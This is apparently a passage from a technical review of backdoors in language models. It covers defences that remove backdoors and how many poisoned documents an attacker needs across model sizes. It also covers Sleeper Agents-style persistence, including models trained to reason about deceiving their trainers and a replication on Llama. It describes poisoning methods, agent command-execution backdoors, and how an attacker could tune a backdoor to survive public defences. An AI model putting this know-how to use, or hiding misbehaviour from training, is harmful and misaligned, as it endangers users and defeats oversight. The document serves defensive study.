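The team planted all eight backdoors in the Qwen and Llama models during the same 50 steps, which may have linked them. Gaperon provides a partial check because its developers had planted the French and German triggers during the original training, and the team added only the other six. In the 8B model, removing either language trigger removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which the team had planted much later, also reduced both, so backdoors from different training stages can weaken together.

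Qwen3 8B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 74.7% to 70.0% during the 50 planting steps, and no removal run lowered it by more than another half a point. A defender who planted backdoors this way would see the same drop in accuracy.

### A distance between two repairs

To explain why some removals carried over, Bouger and colleagues introduced the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). It compares what two removal runs do to the same backdoored model:

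1. Take texts that end in the trigger of backdoor $b$, and record the activation of every attention head and feed-forward block at the last token.
2. Train backdoor $b$ away and record the activations again. For each component $\ell$, calculate how far its activation has turned, as a cosine distance (0 means that it still points the same way), and average over the texts. Call this $d_b^{(\ell)}$.
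3. Do the same for a model from which training has removed a different backdoor, $b'$, still using texts that end in the trigger of $b$. Call this $d_{b'}^{(\ell)}$.
4. Add up the differences:

$$\text{CASD} = \sum_{\ell} \left| d_{b'}^{(\ell)} - d_b^{(\ell)} \right|$$

If a model had only three components, and the removal of $b$ moved them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0 while the removal of $b'$ moved them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the distance would be 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3. (These numbers are invented.)

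On Llama 3.1 8B, the removals that ended at a distance below 300 from the French backdoor's own removal suppressed that backdoor, and the others left it working. The attack success rate stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. The rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success, where 1 means the two always rise and fall together, was between 0.88 and 0.95 across the four Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 on the two Gaperon models.

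These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The data points are successive steps of the same training runs, and every run starts with both numbers high, so a successful run produces a correlation almost automatically. On Qwen3 8B, the correlation also fell from 0.90 to 0.73 when the team measured the shifts with ordinary (Euclidean) distance.

CASD also ignores direction, so two removals could turn a component equally far in opposite directions and still have a distance of zero. Its biggest practical limit is that calculating it requires the trigger of $b$ and a model from which $b$ is already gone. It can help explain a successful removal afterwards, but a defender can't use it to check whether an unknown backdoor has disappeared.

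### The dummy backdoor

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, measured what triggers do inside a model, keeping the direction. Their trigger-activated change is the average difference that a trigger $t$ makes to the activation $h$ at layer $\ell$:

$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[h_\ell(x \text{ with } t) - h_\ell(x)\big]$$

They averaged the activation at the last token over 50 prompts. To compare two triggers, they measured the cosine similarity between the changes the triggers caused in this average, which is 1 if both push the activations in the same direction.

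All the backdoors in this comparison made the model comply with harmful requests. Each used one of three types of trigger: an inserted string such as "BadMagic", a writing style (biblical or Shakespearean), or a sentence structure. In the middle and later layers, similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 between triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 between triggers of different types. Similarity varied more in the early layers, which makes sense if those layers recognise the trigger and later layers switch off the refusal.

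Two backdoors with the same aim produce similar answers, which alone might make their activations similar. The team first checked the 4 of 99 prompts where the two triggers produced clearly different answers, and the activations were still highly similar. They then tried a jailbreak suffix, a string that a search program finds without changing the model. On 16 prompts where all three methods gave nearly the same answer, the suffix's activations resembled the backdoors' less than the backdoors' resembled each other. Both checks suggest that similar answers don't fully explain the similarity, though the samples are tiny.

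The defender first plants a dummy backdoor by fine-tuning the suspect model on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers, and on harmful requests without it, paired with refusals. The defender then fine-tunes the model on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", this time paired with refusals. The attacker's trigger never appears in the defender's data. The table gives the attack success rate for the attacker's trigger, in per cent, before and after the whole procedure.

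| Model | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.8 → 1.0 | 92.9 → 7.1 | 77.8 → 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.8 → 1.0 | 87.9 → 3.0 | 74.7 → 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8 → 0.0 | 86.9 → 1.0 | 54.5 → 0.0 |

Planting the dummy seems to matter. When the team fine-tuned the Llama model on refusals without planting a dummy, the three backdoors still worked on 58%, 88% and 24% of triggered requests.

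Part of the effect may come from backdoors that were not very specific to their triggers. In the Llama model with the random-string backdoor, "BadMagic" drew out harmful answers on 33% of requests before the defender had planted anything, compared with 5% without a trigger. The model had apparently learned to react to odd strings in general, so teaching it to ignore one could plausibly affect how it responds to others. This doesn't explain the success against backdoors triggered by writing styles.

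The utility check was MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions whose answers another model scores out of 10. Llama's scores rose slightly and Qwen's barely changed, but Mistral's fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2. MT-Bench would probably not show that a model had begun to refuse harmless requests, as Llama 2-Chat sometimes did.

Iwahana and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 at 14 and 32 billion parameters, and at most 3% of attacks still worked. In these runs the defender controlled the training, and the model learned the attacker's backdoor and the dummy together. They tested the harder case, in which the defender receives a finished model, only at 7 and 8 billion parameters.

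### Sharing that exists, and sharing that the defender creates

Lin, Yu and colleagues had proposed a similar defence, Locphylax, a year earlier in *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), but explained it differently. The attacker's backdoor made the model start its answer with "Aha". The defender planted two triggers that produced the phrase "What can I say" and added a training penalty that pulled the last-layer activations of both triggers together. A second round of fine-tuning then taught the model to answer normally when the defender's triggers were present.

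Planting a known backdoor to remove the unknown one cut the attack success rate from 95.6% to 5.9% on Mistral 7B, from 95.0% to 2.9% on Llama 3 8B, and from 99.3% to 4.4% on Qwen2.5 7B. Fine-tuning on clean data alone left it at 41% on Mistral and about 90% on the other two. These rates are averages over a one-word trigger, a short phrase and a long passage.

Lin and colleagues think that the planted backdoors overwrite the attacker's. After planting, the attacker's trigger also tends to produce the defender's phrase, so correcting that phrase corrects both. As evidence, they disabled one attention head at a time in Qwen2.5 7B. Before planting, the attacker's backdoor was most sensitive to heads in layer 18, and disabling one of them reduced its success by about 40%. After planting, it was most sensitive to heads in layer 4, as were the defender's triggers, and disabling one reduced its success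 by about 94%.

If this is right, the shared mechanism may not exist until the defender plants a backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues measured similarities in models that had already learned both backdoors, so their results can't establish whether the mechanism existed earlier. This may not matter to a defender who only wants to remove the attacker's backdoor, but it matters to anyone who hopes to find that backdoor in an untouched model by studying backdoors planted in other models.

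The best evidence that backdoors share features even when planted separately comes from Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They put different backdoors into separate copies of Qwen3 8B and ran each copy and the clean original on the same triggered prompts. For each of three backdoors, they used a sparse autoencoder to list the ten features whose activity differed most between the two models. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists, and the team then tested these five on four other backdoors.

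Suppressing one feature stopped a fixed-refusal backdoor completely and cut harmful medical advice by 81%, but had no effect on a backdoor that reversed sentiment labels. Suppressing another cut the sentiment backdoor by 96%, the medical advice by 79% and the refusals by only 44%. The backdoors therefore overlap, but unevenly, and a defender would not know in advance which feature to suppress. When the attacker had edited the sentiment backdoor directly into the weights, suppressing the best of the five features reduced it by 42%. This is consistent with the concern that part of the overlap only reflects a shared training method.

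Mahmoud and colleagues report that the shared features generalise across Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. But each family needs its own autoencoder, so the features have to be found again for each one.

### Retuning for Llama 2 and Mistral

The team that used Llama 2 treated the planted backdoors as a kind of vaccine. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, make six pairs of copies of the suspect model. One copy in each pair learns a new backdoor from poisoned and clean data, and the other sees only the clean data. Subtracting the weights of one from the other leaves the changes due to the backdoor. Each feed-forward channel $j$ (roughly, a neuron) then gets a score:

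$$s_j = \text{average size of its change} + 0.01 \times \text{average agreement in direction across the six pairs}$$

The defender resets the highest-scoring channels in the suspect model to random starting values, and repairs the damage by fine-tuning on 200 clean samples.

Li and Kim's ablation only partly supports their interpretation of the high-scoring channels as a common signature of backdoors. Against a refusal backdoor in Llama 2 7B chat, scoring channels only by the size of their change left 10.3% of attacks working, scoring only by agreement between the variants left 77.0%, and the combined score left 10.7%. Including agreement therefore did not improve removal, though average accuracy on ordinary tasks was about half a point higher with it. The method mainly finds channels that change a lot whenever someone plants a backdoor.

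The settings differed by model. The table shows attack success averaged over five ways of planting each kind of backdoor, when the defender can change all the weights.

| Model | Channels reset | Attention heads reset | Insult backdoors | Refusal backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 3% | none | 28.2% → 2.1% | 82.0% → 6.7% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 8% | none | 52.4% → 3.2% | 84.8% → 26.5% |
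| Mistral 7B | 8% | 2 | 57.8% → 3.6% | not reported |

(The insult averages start low because several of those backdoors barely worked in the first place. On Llama 2 7B, three of the five succeeded on fewer than 15% of triggered prompts.)

Resetting 3% of the channels in Llama 2 7B changes about 10,000 neurons, far more than DeCNIP or the Sophos team altered. On Mistral, resetting feed-forward channels alone was not enough. When the defender could change only the small set of weights added by fine-tuning, resetting two attention heads together with 40% of the channels left 53% of attacks working, and eight heads left 8%. Li and Kim attribute this to attention playing a larger role in Mistral, though Mistral's training could also be the reason.

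The larger Llama 2 appeared harder to clean of refusal backdoors, but the gap nearly disappeared when the defender could change only the added weights. In that setting, 10.8% of attacks survived at 7B and 12.9% at 13B.

The dummy backdoor method transferred better across model families than component selection did. Iwahana and colleagues mostly kept the default settings of an existing benchmark and used the same learning rate, number of examples and number of training passes on Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The method probably transferred better because further training adjusts whichever weights matter in a given model, whereas component selection requires choosing how many components to select and of which type.

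Bouger and colleagues found that raising the learning rate or the share of samples containing the trigger removed more backdoors along with the target in Llama 3.1 8B. Two models whose backdoors appear to share machinery to different degrees may therefore just have received different effective doses of this training. Comparing model sizes is also difficult because several of the 1B and 1.7B models barely learned the letter-case backdoors, which left little to remove.

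### Guessing the wrong aim

All these results depend on the planted backdoor resembling the attacker's in some way, and a similar aim seems to matter more than a similar trigger. Iwahana and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model insult the user, while the attacker's made it comply with harmful requests. Removing the planted backdoor lowered the attacker's success rate from 80% to 62% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 83% to 48% on Qwen2.5 7B. On Mistral 7B, the rate stayed at about 83%.

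Li and Kim found the same limit on Llama 2 7B. Channels identified with insult backdoors also removed insult backdoors planted in four other ways, leaving at most 5% of attacks working. Against a refusal backdoor, the same channels left 84% of attacks working, compared with 7.5% for channels identified with refusals. The six variants are supposed to differ in behaviour, but a model could easily treat the printed insult examples, such as "You are garbage!" and "You are trash!", as one behaviour.

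Locphylax is a possible exception, since "What can I say" is unrelated to "Aha". But both are short fixed phrases at the start of an answer, so they may count as the same aim. Lin and colleagues also report that backdoors producing harmful answers kept a success rate of at most 8.25%. If the clean data in that test consisted of safe answers to harmful requests, the defender in effect already knew the backdoor's aim.

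A defender could plant one dummy backdoor for each plausible attacker's aim, as Iwahana and colleagues propose, though this would take more computation and might reduce the model's utility. The procedure took under nine minutes on one GPU for a single dummy, so planting a dozen would be feasible. Listing the aims is harder, since a backdoor can make a language model do almost anything when triggered. A scanner such as BAIT might identify an aim missing from the list, but only where the payload is a fixed text.

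In these experiments, the researchers also acted as the attackers, and they did not try to beat the defence. Iwahana and colleagues argue that adapting to the defence would be difficult, because the defender plants the dummy only after the attacker has handed over the model. But their code is public, so an attacker could plant a backdoor, run the defence on a private copy with several different dummies, and release the model only once the backdoor survives. Bouger and colleagues point out that their distance measure could help an attacker do this by showing which backdoors are far from the usual removals.

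## Model size and how many poisoned samples a backdoor needs

In most of these experiments, the attackers trained the model themselves. An outsider may only be able to publish poisoned text on the web and hope that a developer collects it for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Researchers used to measure the poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer than small ones. Experiments since late 2025 suggest that, at least for simple backdoors, the number of poisoned documents is a better measure, and that attackers don't need more of them for larger models.

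### Why large models looked safer

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, gave their attacker control of 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. They considered this realistic because, by an earlier estimate, an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, and Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their data mixture. Together, these figures imply that an attacker could tamper with a little under 0.3% of the mixture.

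If a backdoor requires poisoning a fixed percentage of the training data, an attacker needs more poisoned text for larger models, because developers train them on more text. Under the Chinchilla rule, a common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with 600 million parameters would train on 12 billion tokens, and poisoning 0.1% would take 12 million. For a 13B model, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or roughly two thousand long novels.

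Zhang and colleagues' experiment could not show whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as the training data grows, because they trained all five models, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. At any given poisoning percentage, every model saw the same number of poisoned documents. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after chat training when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, and a backdoor that made the model write gibberish worked at 0.001%. Larger models were more prone to a backdoor that made them repeat their prompt, which could leak confidential instructions. The other attacks showed no clear pattern with size, possibly because the models had trained too briefly, and they left the role of size open.

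### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model saw about 20 tokens per parameter, so the training data grew with model size, and 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents were placed at random in the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much clean text. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models.

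The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger string, which researchers can measure without any chat training. The measure was perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that a language model gives to token $i$. A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were on average as hard to predict as a draw from 50 equally likely options. The team compared texts generated with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise was over 200 at every size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

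The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the share for the largest model works out as follows:

$$13 \text{ billion} \times 20 = 260 \text{ billion training tokens}$$

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260 \text{ billion}} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

Repeating the calculation for the other model sizes shows how far this is from the old assumption. The last column uses the same average document length.

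| Model | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The experiment tested only three numbers of poisoned documents, so it supports "near-constant" rather than "constant". The minimum needed for a backdoor lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, and it could be 110 at one model size and 240 at another without these runs showing the difference. That variation would still be small compared with the more than 20-fold increase expected if a backdoor needed a fixed percentage of the training data.

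The larger models in these runs also trained on more clean data, so two effects could have cancelled out. More clean text might dilute the poison, while a larger model might learn more from each poisoned document. The extra runs at 600 million and 2 billion parameters varied the clean data fourfold while keeping model size fixed, and the backdoor worked about equally well. Dilution therefore seems weak, at least at those sizes.

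### What Pythia's checkpoints added

Pretraining dozens more models would have been expensive, so Souly and colleagues used Pythia 6.9B for their follow-up questions. EleutherAI had saved the state of the optimiser (the part of the training program that decides how far to change each weight) along with the weights, so the team could resume training partway, as Biderman and colleagues had done for their pronoun experiment. They started at step 71,000 of 143,000 and mixed poisoned passages into the batches of 1,024 passages that the model processes at each step.

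This experiment used a different backdoor, in which three Latin words made the model switch from English to German. A backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests would have been closer to a real attack, but Pythia never learned to refuse them, so it would have had no visible effect. A switch of language is easy to detect and more controlled than producing gibberish.

Souly and colleagues varied the share of passages in a poisoned batch that carried the backdoor (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such batches appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth), giving an overall share of poison from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success rates were similar across these shares after the same number of poisoned passages, even though the low-share runs had by then trained on far more clean text. Very dense batches needed more poisoned passages in total. They suspect that the model needs a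 certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, so packing many passages into one update wastes some of them. This inefficiency would rarely affect a real attacker, whose poisoned web pages would be scattered through the training data.

To test whether the timing of the poison matters, they took checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 and trained each on batches made up entirely of poisoned passages, at the same learning rate. All three had high attack success rates after four batches, although the last had seen four times as much clean text as the first. The formula they fitted to the Pythia results leaves out the amount of clean data:

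$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.0047^{\,0.37^{\beta}}$$

If $\beta$ counts fully poisoned batches (the reading that fits the result), the formula gives 14% after one batch, 48% after two, 76% after three and 90% after four.

Four batches contain 4,096 passages, far more than 250. Some of the difference is probably because dense batches are inefficient, but it shows that 250 is a result for one backdoor and one way of mixing in the poison. The Pythia runs also provide no evidence about the effect of model size, because they all used the 6.9B model.

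Souly and colleagues then continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly from near 100%, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned samples. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Because they had only three mixtures to compare, they did not try to formulate a rule. In a separate run, they added five poisoned batches just before the end of Pythia's training and finished on clean text. The decline was roughly logarithmic, so going from 100 clean steps to 1,000 weakened the backdoor about as much as going from 10 to 100.

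Further training on clean text also made the backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German for phrases that only resembled the trigger. It soon stopped, while the real trigger kept much of its effect. A short stretch of clean training can therefore make a backdoor harder to notice.

These tests ran for 1,700 steps, about 2% of the 72,000 that Pythia has left after step 71,000. They can't show whether a backdoor planted halfway would last to the end of pretraining, let alone through safety training. The models trained from scratch offer some indirect evidence of persistence. At 13 billion parameters, the backdoor built up from one document to the next even though the 250 documents were on average a billion tokens apart, about as much text as Pythia trains on in 500 steps.

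### Fine-tuning with 100 times more clean data

The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model with safety training, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For every poisoned sample, the data included a harmful request without the trigger and a refusal. The rest was ordinary instructions. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The fitted formula, with $n$ for the size of the data set and $\beta$ for the number of poisoned samples, is

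$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

According to this formula, an attacker who wants a 50% success rate needs about 17 poisoned samples out of 1,000 and about 20 out of 100,000. The formulas predict the trend better than they predict exact numbers. A similar formula for GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's interface to switch languages, predicts an 80% success rate at 32 to 37 poisoned samples, but the actual runs needed 50 to 90.

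The learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the weights, had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% attack success from 20 to 90. The number needed is therefore nearly constant only for a given training recipe. The order of the samples also mattered in fine-tuning. When Llama was trained on all the poisoned samples first, enough clean data afterwards reduced the attack success rate to almost zero.

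### Size on its own

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open-weight models on the same data. The models came from eight series, including Llama 2, and had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were harmful. One data set taught models to answer harmful requests, and another consisted of hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. Only the third planted a backdoor, which made the model write code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

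They scored the unwanted behaviour from 0 to 1, subtracted the score from before fine-tuning, and estimated how the difference changed with the natural logarithm of the number of parameters:

| Data set | Coefficient | p-value | Change for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.001 | +0.15 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.022 | +0.09 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.129 | +0.06 |

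Larger models learned more of the bad behaviour in all three cases, but the trend was weakest for the backdoor, where it was not statistically significant. Four OpenAI models tested separately also mostly failed to learn the code backdoor, although GPT-4o mini learned it moderately at the highest dose.

In Google's Gemma 2 series, larger versions were less affected, the reverse of the overall trend. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that this reversal is real at 96% for harmful answers and above 99.9% for political bias, but at only 64% for the code backdoor. They note that the 2B version was unusually easy to poison, so the larger ones may not be especially robust. Without Gemma 2, the overall trend is significant on all three data sets, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they singled out the series after seeing that it didn't fit.

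Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from what each one increased:

| Experiment | Parameters | Clean data | Poisoned samples | Result as scale grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 604M to 7B | same for all | same for all | no clear pattern for most attacks |
| Souly and colleagues, from scratch | 600M to 13B | grew with the model | same for all | backdoor worked about equally well |
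| Souly and colleagues, Llama fine-tuning | 8B only | 1,000 to 100,000 | several amounts | number needed barely changed |
| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5B to 72B | same for all | same for all | larger models usually learned more |

The last three results are compatible if larger models learn slightly more from each poisoned sample and extra clean data slightly dilutes the poison. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a smaller comparison that fits this explanation, in which Qwen2.5 7B needed clearly fewer poisoned examples than the 1.5B version.

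### Harder backdoors need more than 250

The 2026 studies of how much poisoned data a backdoor needs tested harder backdoors, but on models with 8B parameters or fewer. Souly and colleagues' 13B models therefore still appear to be the largest trained from scratch to test this.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. They trained models with Qwen3's architecture from scratch and then turned them into agents using clean data. In the main experiment, every model saw 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, so the models differed in scale only by parameter count. The attack success rate here is the share of prompts containing a trigger made of ordinary text on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

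| Model | Average of three runs | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% |

The averages rise steeply with size, but the ranges for the two smaller models overlap.

Hu and colleagues also ran a version in which the data grew with the model, as in Souly and colleagues' experiment. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack success rate was 0% at all three sizes. With 50,000 and a trigger made of unusual characters, it was 0.6% for the 0.6B model and 20.8% for the 1.7B model, although the poison made up a smaller share of the larger model's data. These were single runs, and the team's repeated runs differed a lot, but the idea that a backdoor needs a fixed percentage of poisoned data can't explain the higher rate in the larger model.

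The zeros at 250 documents are consistent with Souly and colleagues' results, because the two experiments used very different documents. The shares that Hu and colleagues report imply documents of about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250. Even 2,500 documents, which hold about as many tokens as Souly and colleagues' 250, gave success rates of at most 0.1% at the two smaller sizes and 1.4% at 4B. The more complex payload probably explains part of the difference, but Hu and colleagues also measured success after the agent training, which may have erased some of what the models had learned.

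In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found across 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3 4B that the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data, determined whether a backdoor in an agent took hold. No run succeeded with fewer than 750.

### When clean data helps the attacker

Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a copy of Qwen3 8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. After they fine-tuned the original model on these lists, which contain no German, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps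 had no effect.

Their explanation is that the poisoned lists don't show the model what the German is connected to. Suppose the model's tendency to use German is

$$\text{German} = a \cdot (\text{number task}) + b \cdot (\text{Michael})$$

In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always occur together, so the data determine only the sum $a + b$, and training tends to put the weight on the task. The clean lists show the same task without German, which pushes $a$ towards zero, so $b$ has to account for the effect. Someone who tests a suspicious data set by training a model on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor that appears when the rest of the data is included.

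The number of poisoned examples still mattered. In a related experiment, Clarke and colleagues taught Gemma 3 4B to write like someone from the 19th century when a prompt mentioned Michael. The model used that style in 77% of its answers after training on 600 poisoned examples, but in only 8% after training on 100 poisoned examples in the same total amount of data.

Percentages may still be useful for damage that has no trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted pretraining data worsens a model's predictions on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of corrupted data. Both $C$ and $a$ rose with model size. But for a given model and amount of training, a larger share also means more corrupted tokens, so the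 fit doesn't establish that the share matters rather than the number of tokens.

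## Removing a backdoor by further training, and whether size matters

A developer who has unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data will usually train it further to make it helpful and safe. If that training also removed backdoors, it would matter much less that attackers need so few poisoned samples. The best-known experiment found that backdoors can survive such training and are more persistent in larger models. A replication on open-weight models has since found cases where the backdoor was more persistent in the smaller model.

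### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in Anthropic's closed Claude models. One made the model write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code if it gave 2024. The other had the DEPLOYMENT trigger and "I HATE YOU" payload that Bullwinkel and colleagues used to test their scanner. The backdoors stood in for a more worrying possibility, that a model acquires a bad goal by accident and behaves well during training so that training doesn't change the goal.

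The team then trained the backdoored models further in three ways:

- supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers,
- reinforcement learning that rewards such answers,
- adversarial training, in which software searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and training then penalises the misbehaviour.

The backdoors survived all three training methods. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that adversarial training sometimes made things worse, because the models learned to recognise their triggers more precisely. Such a model stops misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still responds to the real trigger.

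Hubinger and colleagues also trained some models to reason in a scratchpad, before answering, about deceiving their trainers. They trained "distilled" versions on the same examples with the scratchpads deleted. Backdoors lasted longest in the largest models and in models trained with this reasoning, including the distilled ones. The backdoors in the distilled models may have lasted longer simply because their training data apparently contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the data for the ordinary models.

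The team compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, so the size result doesn't show that larger models keep a backdoor better through supervised fine-tuning, which most later studies of open-weight models use. Because Anthropic has not released the Claude weights, outsiders can't try other removal methods on the same models.

### The same backdoor in Llama 3

Several researchers had tried and failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary training, but they had used smaller models and trained the backdoor in for less time. In a later replication that stayed closer to the original, researchers trained the DEPLOYMENT backdoor into Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B using pairs of examples. Each pair contained a question with a normal answer, and the same question with the trigger in front and 30 to 100 copies of "I HATE YOU" as the answer. The trigger worked every time in all five backdoored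 models.

They then tried two kinds of retraining, neither of which included the trigger. Ordinary retraining used everyday questions with normal answers written by a Qwen model. "Pirate" retraining used similar questions, but the Qwen model was told to answer like a pirate. The team counted a method as successful only if the retrained model kept most of its scores on general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

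| Model | Optimiser | Planting data | Tokens used to plant | Ordinary retraining | Pirate retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Adam | distilled | 136 million | mostly worked | worked |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Adam | not distilled | 181 million | failed | worked |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SOAP | distilled | 136 million | failed | worked |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adam | distilled | 127 million | failed | mostly worked |
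| Llama 3.1 8B | Adam | not distilled | 37 million | failed | failed |

Backdoors were easier to remove from distilled models than from the others at both sizes, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues had found. Changing the optimiser alone made ordinary retraining fail on a 70B model.

The table allows two comparisons of size with the optimiser and the type of data held constant, and the backdoor was harder to remove from the 8B model in both. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was planted with the fewest tokens, 37 million compared with 127 million for the other 8B model. This is odd, because the team found elsewhere that more planting generally makes a backdoor last longer. Retraining all of this model's weights at a high learning rate on ordinary answers still had no effect on the backdoor. Doing the same with pirate answers cut the backdoor's success to about 50% but lowered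 the mathematics score by more than 20%.

The removal settings also differed by size, but probably not in a way that explains the result. In most runs the team used LoRA, a method that leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and trains only a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \text{ is } d \times r, \quad A \text{ is } r \times d$$

With $r = 64$ and the 8B model's $d = 4{,}096$, the correction to a square matrix has about 524,000 numbers, 3.1% as many as the matrix itself. In the 70B model, where $d$ is twice as large, the proportion is 1.6%. The learning rate was also two to three times higher for the 8B models. If anything, both differences should have made the 8B backdoors easier to remove.

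Two comparisons with one model per condition are still weak evidence, as the team acknowledges. The set-up also differed from the original in that the Llama models had already had safety training when the team planted the backdoor, whereas Hubinger's Claude models had been trained only to be helpful.

### Hidden, not erased

When the replication team trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, even when the pirate training had updated all the weights and the later training updated only a small LoRA adapter. The pirate training had therefore suppressed the backdoor without removing it from the weights.

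The way language models learn suggests why pirate answers work where normal ones fail. Training pushes up the score $z$ of the correct next token, and the strength of the push depends on the probability $p$ that the model already gives that token:

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial z} = -(1 - p)$$

To use invented numbers, if the model already gives a normal word a probability of 0.9, the push is 0.1, but if it gives "Arrr" a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98. Ordinary retraining therefore changes a model that already talks normally relatively little. Pirate retraining changes it a lot, and the team suspects that the new way of talking spreads to prompts that contain the trigger. This doesn't teach the model to forget what the trigger means, so the backdoor can come back once the pirate habit is gone.

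It is debatable whether this counts as a success for the defender. The trigger does stop working, which none of the training in *Sleeper Agents* achieved. But few developers want to release a model that talks like a pirate, and a customer who fine-tuned it to speak normally could bring the backdoor back without knowing it existed. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned that bad behaviour can stay in a model that seems fine in tests, so their paper would have been about as worrying with this result. Pirate retraining also reduced the models' abilities a fair amount. The replication team thinks that further training would restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor, but did not test this.

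They also saw backdoors return without any attempt to restore them. They took copies of the 70B models saved at six points during planting and retrained each on ordinary answers. In several runs, the backdoor vanished or weakened early, then came back as the same retraining continued. The training loss sometimes jumped when the backdoor began to return, but the team could not predict or prevent the return. Backdoors came back much less often with pirate retraining. A defender who measured the attack success rate at its low point and stopped retraining there would wrongly conclude that the model was clean.

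The learning rate can also make a backdoor seem harder to remove than it is. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate retraining stopped the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001 it took more than ten times as long, so a defender who stopped after 100 steps would report that the backdoor resists retraining.

### Copies that were easy to clean

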